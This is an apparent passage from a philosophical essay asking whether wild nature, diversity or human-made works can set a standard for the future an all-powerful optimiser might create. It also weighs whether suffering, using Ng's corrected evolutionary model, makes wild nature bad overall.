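Baum and Owe say the figure of 80 to 90 is only a rough expression of their intuition, but it shows that they care about structure, which a count of types leaves out. Wild communities have this kind of structure, usually with a few common species and many rare ones, but they are far less even than the group Baum and Owe would choose.

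In the third case, the cosmic genie returns, and this time it correctly carries out any moral theory its owner chooses. Baum and Owe point out that non-utilitarians might also end up tiling the universe. Someone who values only the flourishing of ecosystems might ask for endless copies of whichever ecosystem flourishes most. If that were a rainforest, the cosmos would be full of life but have very little diversity.

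Baum and Owe disagree about what to ask the genie for. One would use diversity only as a tiebreaker, with the genie maximising the other values first and then choosing the most diverse of the equally good results. This author accepts tiling if a single kind of tile is even slightly better than every alternative. The other would give diversity a small weight. Suppose a tiled cosmos scores 100 for wellbeing and 0 for diversity, and a varied one scores 95 and 100. If each point of diversity is worth *a* points of wellbeing, the varied cosmos is better whenever *a* is above 0.05. Both authors think diversity matters much less than the other values, so neither would give nature much protection for the sake of its diversity.

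### Too much of it

The philosopher Katie McShane thinks there could be too much biodiversity. Baum and Owe quote her description of a world with so many, and such different, kinds of inhabitants that it has hardly any "unity, cohesion, or integrity". They reply that such a world would be bad because its ecosystems would work badly, an instrumental problem that their box avoids.

That reply works only if unity has no value of its own. On a richness theory, unity is part of what makes a world good, so losing it makes the world worse even if every creature gets along well. A richness theorist could also doubt that the box is possible, since it is hard to make a group's members as different as possible without changing how well they fit together. McShane's objection seems right about diversity alone, and it is a reason to prefer richness.

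Mosquera (2015), in *The Harm They Inflict When Values Conflict*, objects that protecting diversity can hurt individuals. Conservationists kill many animals from invasive species to restore an earlier mix of plants, and people oppose reducing predation because the world might lose some predators. Mosquera accepts that diversity has value, mostly because healthy ecosystems benefit the animals in them, but denies that it can outweigh suffering that people could prevent without great sacrifice. Diversity of opinion is no great achievement in itself either, as Mosquera illustrates with the imaginary Diversyland, where nearly everyone has a different opinion and most of the opinions are stupid.

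This is a good objection to some conservation policies, but it applies less to the genie, which could create new kinds of creature from barren rock without killing anything. Mosquera makes a similar point against people who value nature's diversity for its beauty. If diversity were what they wanted, we would expect laboratories to be full of scientists designing new trees and flowers. Most nature lovers would find that idea odd, which suggests that they value something besides diversity, such as wildness or the particular species that exist.

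### Varieties of experience

Livermore avoids the problem of pebbles by counting only differences in experience. Livermore calls this view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". It holds that a world is better if its experiences are more varied, other things being equal. Livermore sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds, because neither contains anyone.

The main example is a choice between two plans for sending frozen embryos to distant stars, on ships that each become a permanent home for about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every colony starts with the same set of genes and remains extremely similar to the others. Under the Unique Plan, each colony starts with different people, but society can afford fewer ships. Livermore stipulates that the Identical Plan produces more total wellbeing, even allowing for the risk that a single flaw ruins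 many colonies, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks the Unique Plan is better in some way has a reason to value diversity of experience for its own sake.

A drawback of this view is that two worlds can contain the same people at the same levels of wellbeing and yet differ in value, and making someone slightly better off can make the world worse if it reduces variety enough. That violates the Pareto principle, which MacAskill's argument for Homogeneity partly relies on. Rejecting that argument may require some violation of this kind.

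Livermore counts only the diversity of good experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Otherwise, a world could become better because somebody in it suffered in a new way. Diversity can also be measured across moments or across whole lives. If three people each have experiences X, Y and Z in that order, the moments within each life vary but the three lives are identical. Livermore prefers to compare lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

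Wild animals matter a great deal on this view, since a bat, an octopus and an elephant presumably experience the world very differently. Livermore thinks this gives some reason not to turn wild animals into well-fed, half-tame ones, even if they would suffer less. But the view also gives reasons to create new kinds of experience, and Livermore mentions reviving extinct species, synthetic organisms and perhaps conscious AI as ways to do so. The view doesn't favour existing species or the way things were before humans interfered.

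### What an optimiser could add

All these accounts make nature's value feature-based, which limits how far they can support nature as a standard. The genie can always leave nature as it is, so its best result on any such measure is at least as good as untouched nature. The two would be equal only if no rearrangement anywhere would improve the score. That is very unlikely, because natural selection doesn't optimise for richness and most of the cosmos has never had any life for it to act on. For example, the genie could raise the total by keeping every reef and forest on Earth and putting something rich and new on a single dead moon.

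These accounts also do not necessarily justify protecting the reefs and forests that already exist. The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that in a world with many species, losing a few would only slightly reduce diversity, yet some environmentalists care intensely about every extinction. The genie could go further and replace each species with a new one that is just as distinctive. Diversity would be as high as before, but the wild species people now love would be gone. Anyone who objects to the exchange must appeal to the history of the old species or to an attachment to those particular species.

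Complexity and diversity therefore count against tiling, but not against optimisation itself. They help to explain why the happiness-tiled cosmos seems impoverished, and an optimiser can add them to its criterion. It would have to define them carefully, because a future optimised for Kolmogorov complexity would be full of random noise, and one optimised for depth might be full of digits of π.

Examples from nature have helped expose mistakes in proposed measures of value. People reject Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of value because it ranks static above a rainforest, and they would be suspicious of any other measure that did the same. The rainforest is a standard for theories of value in the sense that a good theory should rate it highly, though not necessarily highest. Kelly's thesis lists artworks, societies and human relationships alongside ecosystems as examples of richness, so anyone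 who values forests for their richness has to allow that a city or a symphony could be worth more.

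## Created works as a rival to nature

People praise cathedrals and forests for many of the same features, such as intricacy, variety and the way the parts fit together. Languages, cities and sciences have these features too. If such things can be valuable for their own sake, as defenders of wild nature think forests are, then a universe that lost its forests might make up for the loss with its libraries. Nature could still be used for comparison, but there would be no more reason to model a good world on it than on architecture or music, and a minimum standard could just as well be based on the best things people have made.

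An obvious objection to treating created works as a rival to nature is that people make things to use or enjoy. A hammer is valuable because it drives nails, and a song because people enjoy hearing it. To rival nature, a created work needs some value beyond its usefulness and the pleasure it gives.

### How far theories of nature's value extend

Owe and colleagues reviewed theories of why natural things are valuable for their own sake and asked whether each could also cover artificial things. The answer often depends on whether the theory bases value on a thing's features or its origin. If life is valuable because every organism strives to survive and grow, an artificial organism that does the same is valuable too, but it has no such value if life is valuable only in a wild state, free of human interference. The same goes for ecosystems.

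None of this applies to a cathedral, which isn't alive and feels nothing. Only a few theories in the survey could cover it. If beauty is valuable even when nobody sees it, as Moore once thought, a beautiful building could qualify. Writers on aesthetics have found beauty in cities, industrial sites and even shopping centres. Theories that value diversity could include artefacts, though Owe and colleagues found almost no work on whether they should. A few philosophers hold that more or less everything has some value for its own sake, and one of them includes the number 7. If everything were equally valuable, there would be no reason to prefer one future to another, so some of them rank things by complexity, which again raises the question of what sort of complexity matters.

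A bare canyon, like the cathedral, has beauty and intricacy but no life. Rolston values mountains, rivers and geysers because they are always changing and have a story and a creativity of their own, but the same is true of a city.

On other theories, anything people value for its own sake has intrinsic value, which would include even handkerchiefs if somebody valued them that way. Owe and colleagues knew of surveys about wildlife but of no comparable studies of art. Researchers who write about art's "intrinsic value" tend to mean instrumental benefits to the audience, such as pleasure or greater empathy.

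### Creative investment

In *Life's Dominion*, a book about abortion and euthanasia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) puts nature and art on an equal footing, calling them "two traditions of the sacred". People treat a species as inviolable because of the natural process that produced it, and a great painting because of the human creativity that went into it. Dworkin describes these convictions without defending them, and he allows that they may all be inconsistent superstitions, as some sceptics say.

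Dworkin's main interest is human life, which he thinks people hold sacred both because evolution or God produces the organism and because parents, culture and the person's own choices produce the character. He calls these contributions investments and thinks an early death is tragic because it wastes them. This explains why most people think it worse when an adolescent dies than when an infant does, although the infant loses more years. The adolescent already has plans and friendships, and other people have spent years caring for her. The London Review of Books' review of *Life's Dominion* compares such a death with the loss of a tree or a species, which is always regrettable, even when it is the lesser evil.

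Dworkin can say that ending a life is bad without saying that the world needs more lives, because nobody has invested anything in a life that never begins. In his terms, people don't regard human life as "incrementally good". If the same is true of species and works of art, an optimiser would do wrong to pulp a library or clear a rainforest, but would have no reason to fill empty galaxies with new ones. The idea of investment is about what an optimiser may destroy and has little to do with what it should make, so it can't explain why a universe with music might be better than one in which nobody ever thought of music. A music lover can reply that music has both kinds of value, so that losing a great work is a waste and having more great works is also good.

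Two things can have the same kind of value in different amounts. Dworkin explains the abortion dispute as a disagreement about how much weight to give the natural and human investments in a life. Conservatives emphasise the natural investment and liberals the human one, though almost everyone gives some weight to both. He suggests that some conservationists may lean towards the conservative end because they regard the natural order as sacred. Such a person could agree that cathedrals are inviolable and still think that one wild species matters more than all of them. Dworkin finds it ludicrous to call a single death intrinsically worse than the destruction of all human art and knowledge, so he evidently gives human works great weight, though he isn't comparing them with species.

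"Investment" also describes art better than nature, because an architect gives up years that could have gone to something else, while a river gives up nothing to carve a canyon and evolution has no plans that an extinction could frustrate. People who believe in a creator can apply the word to nature more literally. For everyone else, this account of nature's value depends on an analogy with human makers, which is an odd basis for treating nature as the standard.

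### Machines for their own sake

Dworkin's examples of human creation are mostly grand. Steyn (2023), in *The Value of Technology Versus Nature*, extends the argument to spacecraft, ring-pulls and kitchen cabinets that close softly. Steyn has worked as a British civil servant on marine conservation and science funding. He defines technology as artefacts that serve a purpose somebody intended them to serve, and he argues that people should value it above nature, even apart from its usefulness.

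He admits that it may be impossible to prove that anything has intrinsic value. Defenders of nature describe forests in moving terms and hope that readers will agree, and he does the same for the Mars rover. He also uses the example of Rube Goldberg machines, which people admire even though they are absurdly complicated ways to perform a trivial task. But a machine that delights its audience is useful in that way, so a better test would be Moore's, which here means imagining the machine running on a planet where nobody will ever see it. It is hard to feel that the universe is much better for having it there.

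Steyn has a stronger argument, which starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. Knowledge seems better than a lucky true belief, even though both will get a traveller to the right town. Some philosophers say this is because the person who knows deserves credit for getting it right. Steyn argues that a working device that somebody designed is likewise worth more than one that works by accident, because the designed one is an achievement. Nobody builds a rocket alone, but credit can be shared, as it is between a quarterback and the teammate who catches the pass. Steyn thinks this cooperation is part of what makes technology valuable.

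The value of achieving spaceflight goes beyond the knowledge behind it. Suppose NASA's engineers had worked out everything needed for spaceflight and confirmed it with computer simulations, but never built the ship. Steyn thinks that world would be considerably less valuable than one in which the ship flew, although the engineers know just as much in both.

Steyn concedes that, strictly speaking, his argument gives value to making technology rather than to the technology itself. He thinks the difference hardly matters, since anyone who wants more of one will want more of the other. But it does matter over very long periods, because if the value lies in the making, a planet full of machines adds no further value after its makers have died. Defenders of nature, by contrast, think an unvisited forest goes on being valuable for as long as it lasts.

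Steyn also thinks that valuing nature and valuing technology conflict in principle, as personal freedom conflicts with state control, so even unlimited resources would not give everyone what they want. This is plausible for a single place, since no reef can be both wholly wild and wholly made, though the conflict is not always clear-cut. Corals now grow on offshore wind turbines faster than the natural seabed would allow, which thrills some marine biologists, while other people accept artificial reefs only as a last resort. But one planet can be wild while another is covered in machinery, so the conflict is much less severe when deciding how to use a whole universe than when deciding what to do with a stretch of coast.

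### What culture adds to the cosmos

In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella defines culture as "the collective manifestation of value", where value is whatever is valuable to sufficiently complex agents. Culture can include ideas, customs, mass movements and buildings. Because it is collective, it requires several agents who share some interests and pass on information, including to later generations.

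Lupisella argues that even if such agents appeared by pure chance, the universe now literally contains value, meaning and purpose, because it contains beings who have them. He leaves open whether it had value before. If it had none, the lifeless cosmos is worth nothing, and beings with cultures are the source of any standard for judging a future. If it already had some, culture has added to it.

A universe that contains valuing isn't automatically better than one that doesn't. A society devoted to torture would also express what its members value. Lupisella knows that culture has caused devastation, and he hopes that its later stages will be moral and creative. But in that case, morality and creativity are what make the universe better, and culture is good only to the extent that it includes them.

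By Lupisella's definition, the imagined universes differ in how much culture they contain. The happiness-tiled cosmos has an enormous amount of bliss but no culture, because its isolated moments of pleasure involve no shared projects and nothing is passed on between them. The varied civilisation has a great deal of culture. The living planet might have a little, since Lupisella allows that even colonies of bacteria could have a basic form of it. He suggests that diversity may be worth pursuing for its own sake, and expects people who settle beyond Earth to create new branches of culture. A universe containing only the genie's owner would have neither culture nor this diversity, even if the genie filled it with cathedrals.

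### A cathedral, a canyon and two copies

Suppose a canyon and a cathedral are equally intricate and equally beautiful. A machine scans both and builds a perfect copy of each elsewhere, leaving the originals unchanged. Three simple views about intention rank the results differently.

| View | What follows |
|---|---|
| Intention adds value, because a work expresses someone | The cathedral is better than the canyon, and a copy of the canyon that somebody ordered may be better than the canyon itself |
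| Intention removes value, because a work serves its maker | The canyon is better than the cathedral and both copies |
| Only the result counts | All four are equally good |

The first view fits the way people look at art. *Wilderness, the Wild, and Aesthetic Appreciation* gives the example of a patient who receives a drawing as a get-well present. The drawing looks like a joke until the patient learns that it is a minimalist picture of the Appalachian Mountains. Knowing what the artist meant changes what the patient sees, and visitors likewise see more in a cathedral when they know what its builders believed.

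But a work can express something cruel or stupid. Steyn accepts that even an ingenious plan for torture has some value as an instance of creativity, although its evil may outweigh that value. Few people will agree, and it seems more natural to say that intention adds value when it is worthwhile and carried out well. The view is also wrong about canyons, because expressing a designer's wish to sell tickets doesn't make a theme park's replica better than the real one.

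The second view is close to Katz's claim that artefacts are always means to somebody's ends. The cathedral did serve its makers, who wanted somewhere to worship and perhaps to impress neighbouring towns. But a thing can be useful and also valuable for its own sake, as friendship is. A ruined temple no longer serves the people it was meant for, and it would be strange if it became more valuable as people forgot its purpose. Intention does seem to take something away from the copied canyon, as Elliot argued about restored dunes, but that only gives us a reason to prefer real canyons to copies, not to value cathedrals less.

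The third view is the simplest and gives neither nature nor art any special status, but it conflicts with what most people would say about both copies. Its defenders can reply that people have a habit of preferring originals, because copies are usually worse and people dislike being cheated, and that this habit persists even when neither reason applies. The thought experiment can't rule this out.

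Anyone who prefers the original in both pairs needs another view, because the first is wrong about the canyon, the second can't explain why the real cathedral is better than its copy, and the third makes both copies as good as the originals. Dworkin's idea of investment explains both preferences. Generations of masons worked on the cathedral and a river cut the canyon over millions of years, while the machine skipped both processes. *Wilderness, the Wild, and Aesthetic Appreciation* describes how the layers of the Grand Canyon, with the Colorado River looking tiny below, can make a visitor feel how short human history is. The copy's layers would record only what the scanner found.

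The copied cathedral keeps more of what mattered, though. Its arches are still where an architect decided to put them, just as a cheap paperback still contains the novelist's decisions. The canyon never had a design for a copy to preserve. An optimiser could therefore spread great human works across the galaxy with much less loss than it could spread wilderness. But it would soon run out of reasons to continue, because a million copies of a cathedral still contain only one architect's decisions. Steyn likewise distinguishes a single mass-produced bottle, which isn't original, from the design of the bottle, which may be.

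### Works made to maximise a score

An optimiser could design cathedrals that no human would have thought of, each arranged to score as high as possible for beauty. Whether these would be created works in the sense that matters depends partly on what creativity is.

Steyn relies on the philosopher Berys Gaut, who defines creativity as the capacity to produce original and valuable things with flair. Flair involves using judgement where rules don't determine what to do. Painting by numbers isn't creative, because the instructions determine every brushstroke. An optimiser might do rather well by this test, since the instruction "Make the most beautiful building possible" doesn't specify where each stone should go. But the optimiser would exercise judgement only about means, whereas a human architect can decide halfway through that beauty matters less than she thought, and build something plainer.

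Pursuing a score doesn't by itself disqualify a work. Steyn admires the Burj Khalifa largely because, at over 800 metres, it is the tallest building in the world. Engineers try to minimise the weight of spacecraft, and nobody thinks less of them for it. But in these cases people chose the score, also cared about other things, and could have given up the score.

It is less clear who would deserve credit for the optimised cathedrals, since the owner only makes a wish and the genie only carries it out. Steyn observes that people take pride in cooking dinner or knitting a scarf even when they could buy a better one. Nobody takes the same pride in ordering one. If achievement is a large part of what makes human works valuable, a universe that came from one wish would contain far less of that value than its splendour suggests. This objection depends on the optimiser lacking tastes and aims of its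 own, since nothing in Steyn's argument would deny credit to an optimiser that had them.

Languages, cities and sciences need many makers, though a hermit can write a great poem alone. English grew out of what its speakers said when they wanted to be understood, to make a joke or to sound like their friends. Although intentions shaped every part of it, no one designed the whole. *Wilderness, the Wild, and Aesthetic Appreciation* treats art as wilder the less its maker tried to control it, which makes many abstract paintings wilder than highly realistic ones. By that measure, a language is wilder than almost any painting. It has some of what people value in a forest as well as some of what they value in a cathedral.

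Variety alone doesn't produce this. Owe and colleagues suggest that some theories of natural diversity could extend to genetic algorithms, programs that search for a good solution by varying and selecting among many candidates. The candidates can be very diverse, but they have no desires, and the program discards most of them as it searches for the best one. A city contains many people's answers to how to live, and many of the bad answers usually remain.

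To get languages and cities of this kind, an optimiser would have to create people and leave them to make their own, much as it would have to leave its seeded planets alone for their creatures to be wild. It might try to keep control by creating only people whose works it could foresee. It is hard to say whether those works would then belong to the people or to the optimiser, but foreseeing them seems less of a threat to people's authorship than dictating them. Parents who raise a daughter to love the violin may know very well what she will play, but she is still the one playing. Dworkin points out that parents and culture shape everyone, and that people still help to create themselves through their choices.

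## Whether suffering makes wild nature bad overall

Beauty, wildness and richness count in nature's favour, but a rainforest also contains animals that starve, fall ill or are killed by predators. If their suffering outweighs everything good about wild nature, a living planet is worse than nothing, and matching it is too low a minimum standard to be much use. A pure welfarist who thinks wild animals' lives are bad on balance must rank the smiley-face cosmos, which contains no experience, above the living planet.

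The argument from suffering applies only where there are animals. Nothing on a lifeless moon can suffer, so the argument doesn't affect whatever value the moon may have.

### Mill on following nature

John Stuart Mill argued against taking nature as a model long before anyone tried to calculate this balance. His essay *Nature*, published in 1874, a year after his death, distinguishes two meanings of the word. Nature can mean everything that happens, in which case people follow it whatever they do and advice to follow it is meaningless. It can also mean only what happens without human intention. Mill thought it irrational to follow nature in that sense, because useful work consists of changing the natural course of events, as people do when they drain a marsh or put up a lightning rod.

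Mill also thought the advice to follow nature was immoral. Storms, famines and diseases harm people every day in ways that courts would hang a person for. He added that if anything in nature looks designed, it is that a large share of animals spend their lives tormenting and devouring others.

Mill's main target was the habit of drawing moral lessons from nature, and a defender of wilderness can admire a forest without wanting anyone to behave like a parasitic wasp. But his objection also applies to people who would model a world on the forest, because a faithful copy would include the wasps. Mill gives them good reason to be selective about what they copy. He doesn't show that the bad in nature exceeds the good, which would require comparing the amounts of each.

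### Two survivors from ten thousand

The usual argument that it does starts from how animals reproduce:

1. Many species produce far more young than can survive.
2. Most of the young die soon after birth or hatching.
3. Some of them can feel, and their deaths hurt.
4. Lives that short contain little enjoyment to make up for the pain.
5. So the suffering of the many that die young may exceed the enjoyment of the few that grow up.

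In a stable population, the second step follows from the first by arithmetic. Each pair leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed, because the population would grow if more did. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young, about 9,998 of them must die before they can breed, even in a mild climate with few predators.

Suppose that each of the two survivors has a life worth 1,000 hours of enjoyment after subtracting its suffering, and that an hour of dying is as bad as an hour of enjoyment is good. The survivors then contribute 2,000 hours, and the total for the brood depends on the offspring that die.

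| The 9,998 that die young | Their net suffering, in hours | Total for the brood |
|---|---|---|
| All can feel, and each suffers for an hour | 9,998 | −7,998 |
| All can feel, and each suffers for a minute | 167 | +1,833 |
| One in ten can feel, and each of those suffers for an hour | 1,000 | +1,000 |
| All can feel, and each has an hour of enjoyment before an hour of suffering | 0 | +2,000 |

If all the young can feel and those that die enjoy nothing first, the brood's suffering and enjoyment balance when each death takes about 12 minutes. If a minute of dying is ten times as bad as a minute of ordinary enjoyment is good, they balance when each death takes 72 seconds.

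Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Many of the dead are eggs, or larvae so simple that it is unclear whether they feel anything. An animal that dies after a month may have spent most of that month feeding contentedly, or hungry and afraid. Large broods make it possible that suffering outweighs happiness overall, but we can infer very little from brood size about how likely that is.

### Ng's model and its correction

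In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a more general reason for pessimism. He modelled pleasure and pain as incentives that use up an animal's resources, such as energy. In his model, natural selection favours a large difference between how it feels to succeed in reproducing and how it feels to fail, produced with as few resources as possible.

Let *E* be the enjoyment of an animal that reproduces, *S* the suffering of one that fails, and *n* the number of failures for each success. Let *C<sub>E</sub>* and *C<sub>S</sub>* be the resources that go into each feeling. Ng assumes that enjoyment and suffering are equally cheap to produce and that both have diminishing returns, so each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. When *n* is above 1, suffering is the more expensive incentive, because *n* animals bear its cost for every one that bears the cost of enjoyment.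 The cheapest arrangement satisfies

*S′*(*C<sub>S</sub>*) = *nE′*(*C<sub>E</sub>*),

which means that the last unit of resources spent on suffering must produce *n* times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment. With diminishing returns, this happens only if animals spend less on suffering than on enjoyment. Each failure therefore hurts less than each success pleases, but there are more failures. Ng argued from a diagram that the numbers always win, so that total suffering, *nS*, exceeds *E*. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

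Zach Groff, then a doctoral student in economics, noticed that the diagram was misleading and wrote the correction with Ng. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) show that total enjoyment can exceed total suffering even when more animals fail than succeed. Suppose that *C* units of resources produce *C<sup>a</sup>* units of feeling, where *a* is between 0 and 1, so that returns always diminish. Total suffering is then *n*<sup>(1−2*a*)/(1−*a*)</sup> times total enjoyment, where *n* is the number of failures for each success. The table shows the result when *n* is 8, counting the successful animal's enjoyment as 1.

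| *a* | Suffering of each failure | Suffering of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/512 | 1/64 |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumptions, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the top row. Groff and Ng prove that suffering must exceed enjoyment if the square of the function that turns resources into feeling also has diminishing returns, which here means that *a* is below 1/2. They know of no evidence about whether the square has diminishing returns, and conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment, or the reverse.

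They also try a logarithmic function, because perception often works that way. For example, the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. Even once the function is chosen, either enjoyment or suffering can be greater, depending on the resources each animal has for feeling. Suppose ten animals fail for each one that succeeds. By their formulas, if each animal has on average 1 unit of these resources, the successful one has 2.4 units of enjoyment and the ten failures have about 1.0 unit of suffering between them. With an average of 2 units each, the figures are 2.8 and 5.0. Groff and Ng suggest that more resources may correspond to more intense experience, so the animals that feel most would have the worst balance of enjoyment over suffering. They add that a larger brain may need more resources to produce the same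 feeling, which would counteract this effect.

The model is very simple and assumes that feelings exist to reward animals for reproducing and punish them for failing. If fear instead exists to focus attention on danger, the amount of fear depends more on how often danger appears than on the ratio of failures to successes. The model's results can also be hard to believe. With *a* at 3/4 and a brood of 10,000, each doomed hatchling would suffer roughly a hundred-billionth as much as a surviving sibling enjoys, although an injury presumably hurts a young fish however many siblings it has.

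So the correction removes an argument for pessimism without supplying one for optimism, as Groff, who now uses the name Freitas-Groff, explains in a plain summary, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019). Freitas-Groff adds that few people mention the technical argument in conversation, but that many academic and popular writings rest on Ng's paper, or on several sources that all rest on it. *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019), from Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, also reports that either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. Ng's simpler argument from large broods doesn't depend on the faulty diagram, but it assumes that an animal that dies before mating has probably had a bad life, which is most of what the argument needs to prove.

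### What counts as more pleasure than pain

Two people could agree about what every wild animal experiences and still disagree about whether the total is good. One might think that a turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while the other thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for burning alive in a wildfire. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper apparently by Jim Buhler, uses examples like these to show that "more pleasure than suffering" is too vague to settle whether nature is good. More data would help with estimating the hours in the second half of the brood calculation, but not with deciding whether an hour of dying cancels an hour of enjoyment, as the calculation assumes.

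In an online comment, Buhler calls agnosticism about wild animals' welfare understandable but doubts that anyone has a remotely good case that their welfare is positive overall. That seems a fair description of the evidence, but the case for a negative balance has the same gaps. If welfare is all that matters, then, the genie's owner can't be confident that a planet like Earth before humans is better than a barren one.

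### Rolston's defence of the whole process

In *Disvalues in Nature* (1992) and elsewhere, Rolston, who prizes nature's creativity above all, argues that the harms in wild nature are real but belong to a process that is good as a whole. On this view, hunger, predation and death drive the process that produced the things people admire in animals. Deer, for example, are fast because cougars caught the slow ones. A dead deer feeds the cougar and then the soil, so its value passes to other living things. Pain keeps animals away from danger. Rolston's case for wild nature does not rest on the balance of pleasure and pain.

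Rolston's defence explains why nature contains so much suffering, but it gives less reason to think that the results justify it. The defence is strongest when the alternative to a living planet is a dead one, because on Earth only natural selection has ever produced a deer from scratch. It is much weaker when the alternative is the genie, which could make fast deer without any cougars. Someone who still prefers the natural deer must value the process for its own sake, suffering included, or at least value the fact that nobody made the deer.

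People who value nature for its wildness, beauty or variety can accept that wild animals' lives are bad on balance and still think a living planet is good, because they think these values outweigh the harm. Whether they are right depends on how much each value counts. If the animals' welfare is very negative, the other values would have to count for a great deal.

### The moral cost of keeping wilderness

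The philosopher Joshua Duclos looked for a value strong enough to do this. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Abolish Wilderness?* (2023), which Duclos adapted from a book, begins with an argument familiar from fundraising letters. Animals' welfare matters, and destroying wilderness is bad for animals, so we have a moral reason to preserve it. Duclos accepts that animals' welfare matters and draws the opposite conclusion, which he calls the Objection from Welfare:

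1. Some wild animals can feel, and beings that can feel matter morally.
2. People have a moral reason to reduce suffering that is unjust, that the sufferer hasn't chosen and that does the sufferer no good.
3. Wilderness contains vast amounts of such suffering.
4. People could prevent some of it.
5. So people sometimes have a strong moral reason to change wild places.

The second step excludes things like dentistry, which hurts but helps. It also excludes suffering that people knowingly choose for themselves.

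One objection is that right and wrong don't apply in the wild, because no one there is to blame. Duclos answers that a being can matter morally without being responsible for its actions, as infants do, and that suffering can be bad without being anyone's fault, as when a lion attacks a zebra. Another objection is that intervening in ecosystems would make things worse. Without predators, for instance, prey might multiply until they starved. Duclos, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, replies that this is a reason to learn how to intervene properly before trying. The objection he takes most seriously is that we must not harm wild animals but have no duty to help them. He concedes that he hasn't established a strict duty. But someone with $20 to spare has a compelling reason to pay for a dying child's medicine, whether or not it amounts to a duty, and he thinks we have the same kind of reason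 to help wild animals.

His factual evidence is uneven. The variety of ways to die in the wild is hard to dispute, but he also cites the fact that wild animals have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol than domesticated ones. Cortisol can rise during mating and hunting as well as in fear, so it is a poor guide to how an animal feels overall.

The objection doesn't require nature to be bad on balance, though, so the correction of Ng's model doesn't refute it. Suppose the animals in a forest have 100 units of enjoyment and 60 of suffering. Their lives are good on the whole, but the forest would be better for them with 30 units of suffering. Wild nature is therefore a poor standard for a good world even if it contains more enjoyment than suffering. Whether it is better than an empty planet does depend on that balance.

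In the doctoral dissertation *Value, morality, and wilderness*, Duclos (2018) examines what could outweigh the objection from suffering and finds nothing adequate among rational, secular defences of wilderness. He thinks wilderness has a distinctive value as the part of the world most unlike anything human, which is close to Hailwood's view of nature as other. But he takes this to be a value for people, and too weak to outweigh the objection. He suggests that a religious or spiritual view of wilderness might let its defenders set the objection aside without refuting it. If Duclos is right that wilderness is valuable for people, its value should be smaller in galaxies no person will ever know about, while any suffering there would matter just as much.

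### Changing the animals

Duclos says more about why we should intervene than about how. In *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Kyle Johannsen argues that humanity has a collective duty of beneficence to help wild animals, and that for now this mainly means finding safe ways to help. Some writers would reduce suffering by destroying habitats, so that fewer animals are born. Johannsen rejects this because he thinks the duty not to harm animals is generally stronger than the duty to help them.

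His more hopeful proposal is to edit genes. A gene drive passes a chosen gene to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so the gene can spread through a wild population without anyone catching each animal. Johannsen considers using gene drives to make species produce fewer young. If the pair of fish had 20 offspring and still left two survivors, 18 would die early instead of 9,998. The population would stay the same size, and nobody would have to guard it. He accepts that the ecological risks call for a great deal of research first.

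The philosopher Clare Palmer replied that the claim that most wild animals have very bad lives needs better evidence, and that Johannsen underestimates the importance of keeping nature wild. Her first criticism matters less for gene editing than for destroying habitats. Gene editing that prevents painful early deaths can be good for fish even if their lives are already happy on average, whereas destroying habitats to prevent fish from existing is good for them only if their lives would have been bad. Her second criticism is harder to answer, because a sea full of redesigned fish would be less wild than the present one, even if people never interfered with it again.

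The genie could make these changes without ecological accidents, so it would clearly have to choose between wildness and welfare. For now, that choice tends to be hard to see because well-meaning people mispredict the effects of their interventions.

### A billion more Earths

Some people want to spread life instead of redesigning it. They propose directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that they will evolve into biospheres. The chemist Michael Mautner values all life based on genes and proteins, conscious or not, and wants to spread it into the galaxy. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, reports this view as "panbiotic ethics". In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) agree that ethical theories centred on life support the project, but warn that it could produce astronomical amounts of suffering if the microbes' descendants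 can feel.

Having many planets doesn't make the gamble safer, because natural selection would shape the animals on all of them. We therefore couldn't rely on good planets to offset bad ones, as we partly could if each planet's balance of pleasure and pain were a separate matter of luck. If natural selection tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment, it will probably do so on most of a billion planets, and the total will be about a billion times as bad as on one. If it tends to produce more enjoyment, the total will be correspondingly good. On Earth, uncertainty about which is true gives a conservationist reason to wait for more research, but on a billion planets the same uncertainty is about the largest good or evil anyone has ever caused.

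*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* rejects three arguments for taking the gamble. One, the "logger argument", is that if the wild is too cruel to copy, we ought to exterminate existing wild animals, which is absurd. The draft answers that it would be wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, and that this doesn't mean we should kill orphans. Declining to create a being is different from killing one that wants to live. This reply works, but less well for a welfarist who cares only about total welfare, because they still have to explain why the killing isn't worth it.

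Another argument is that wild animals experience more enjoyment than suffering. The draft calls this vague and unproven, and also objects that it sets too low a bar. Ursula Le Guin imagined a city, Omelas, whose people are happy only because one child lives in permanent misery. Its pleasures may exceed its pains, but many people would refuse to found it. The philosopher Gary O'Brien supports a similar standard in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, arguing that people who create sentient beings owe them more than an overall surplus of pleasure over pain, including a reasonable chance of flourishing. Nobody could offer that chance to 9,998 out of 10,000 hatchlings.

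The remaining argument appeals to values other than welfare, such as the worth of ecosystems or the meaning in animals' lives. The draft calls it presumptuous to declare that an animal ought to exist for reasons unrelated to how its life would feel. But this objection treats the argument as a claim about the animals' interests, which few defenders of ecosystems would make. They could admit that the seeding is bad for many animals and still say that it makes the universe better. The philosopher Oskari Sivula has sketched that position without endorsing it, and concedes that it will persuade only people who already value the existence of life very highly.

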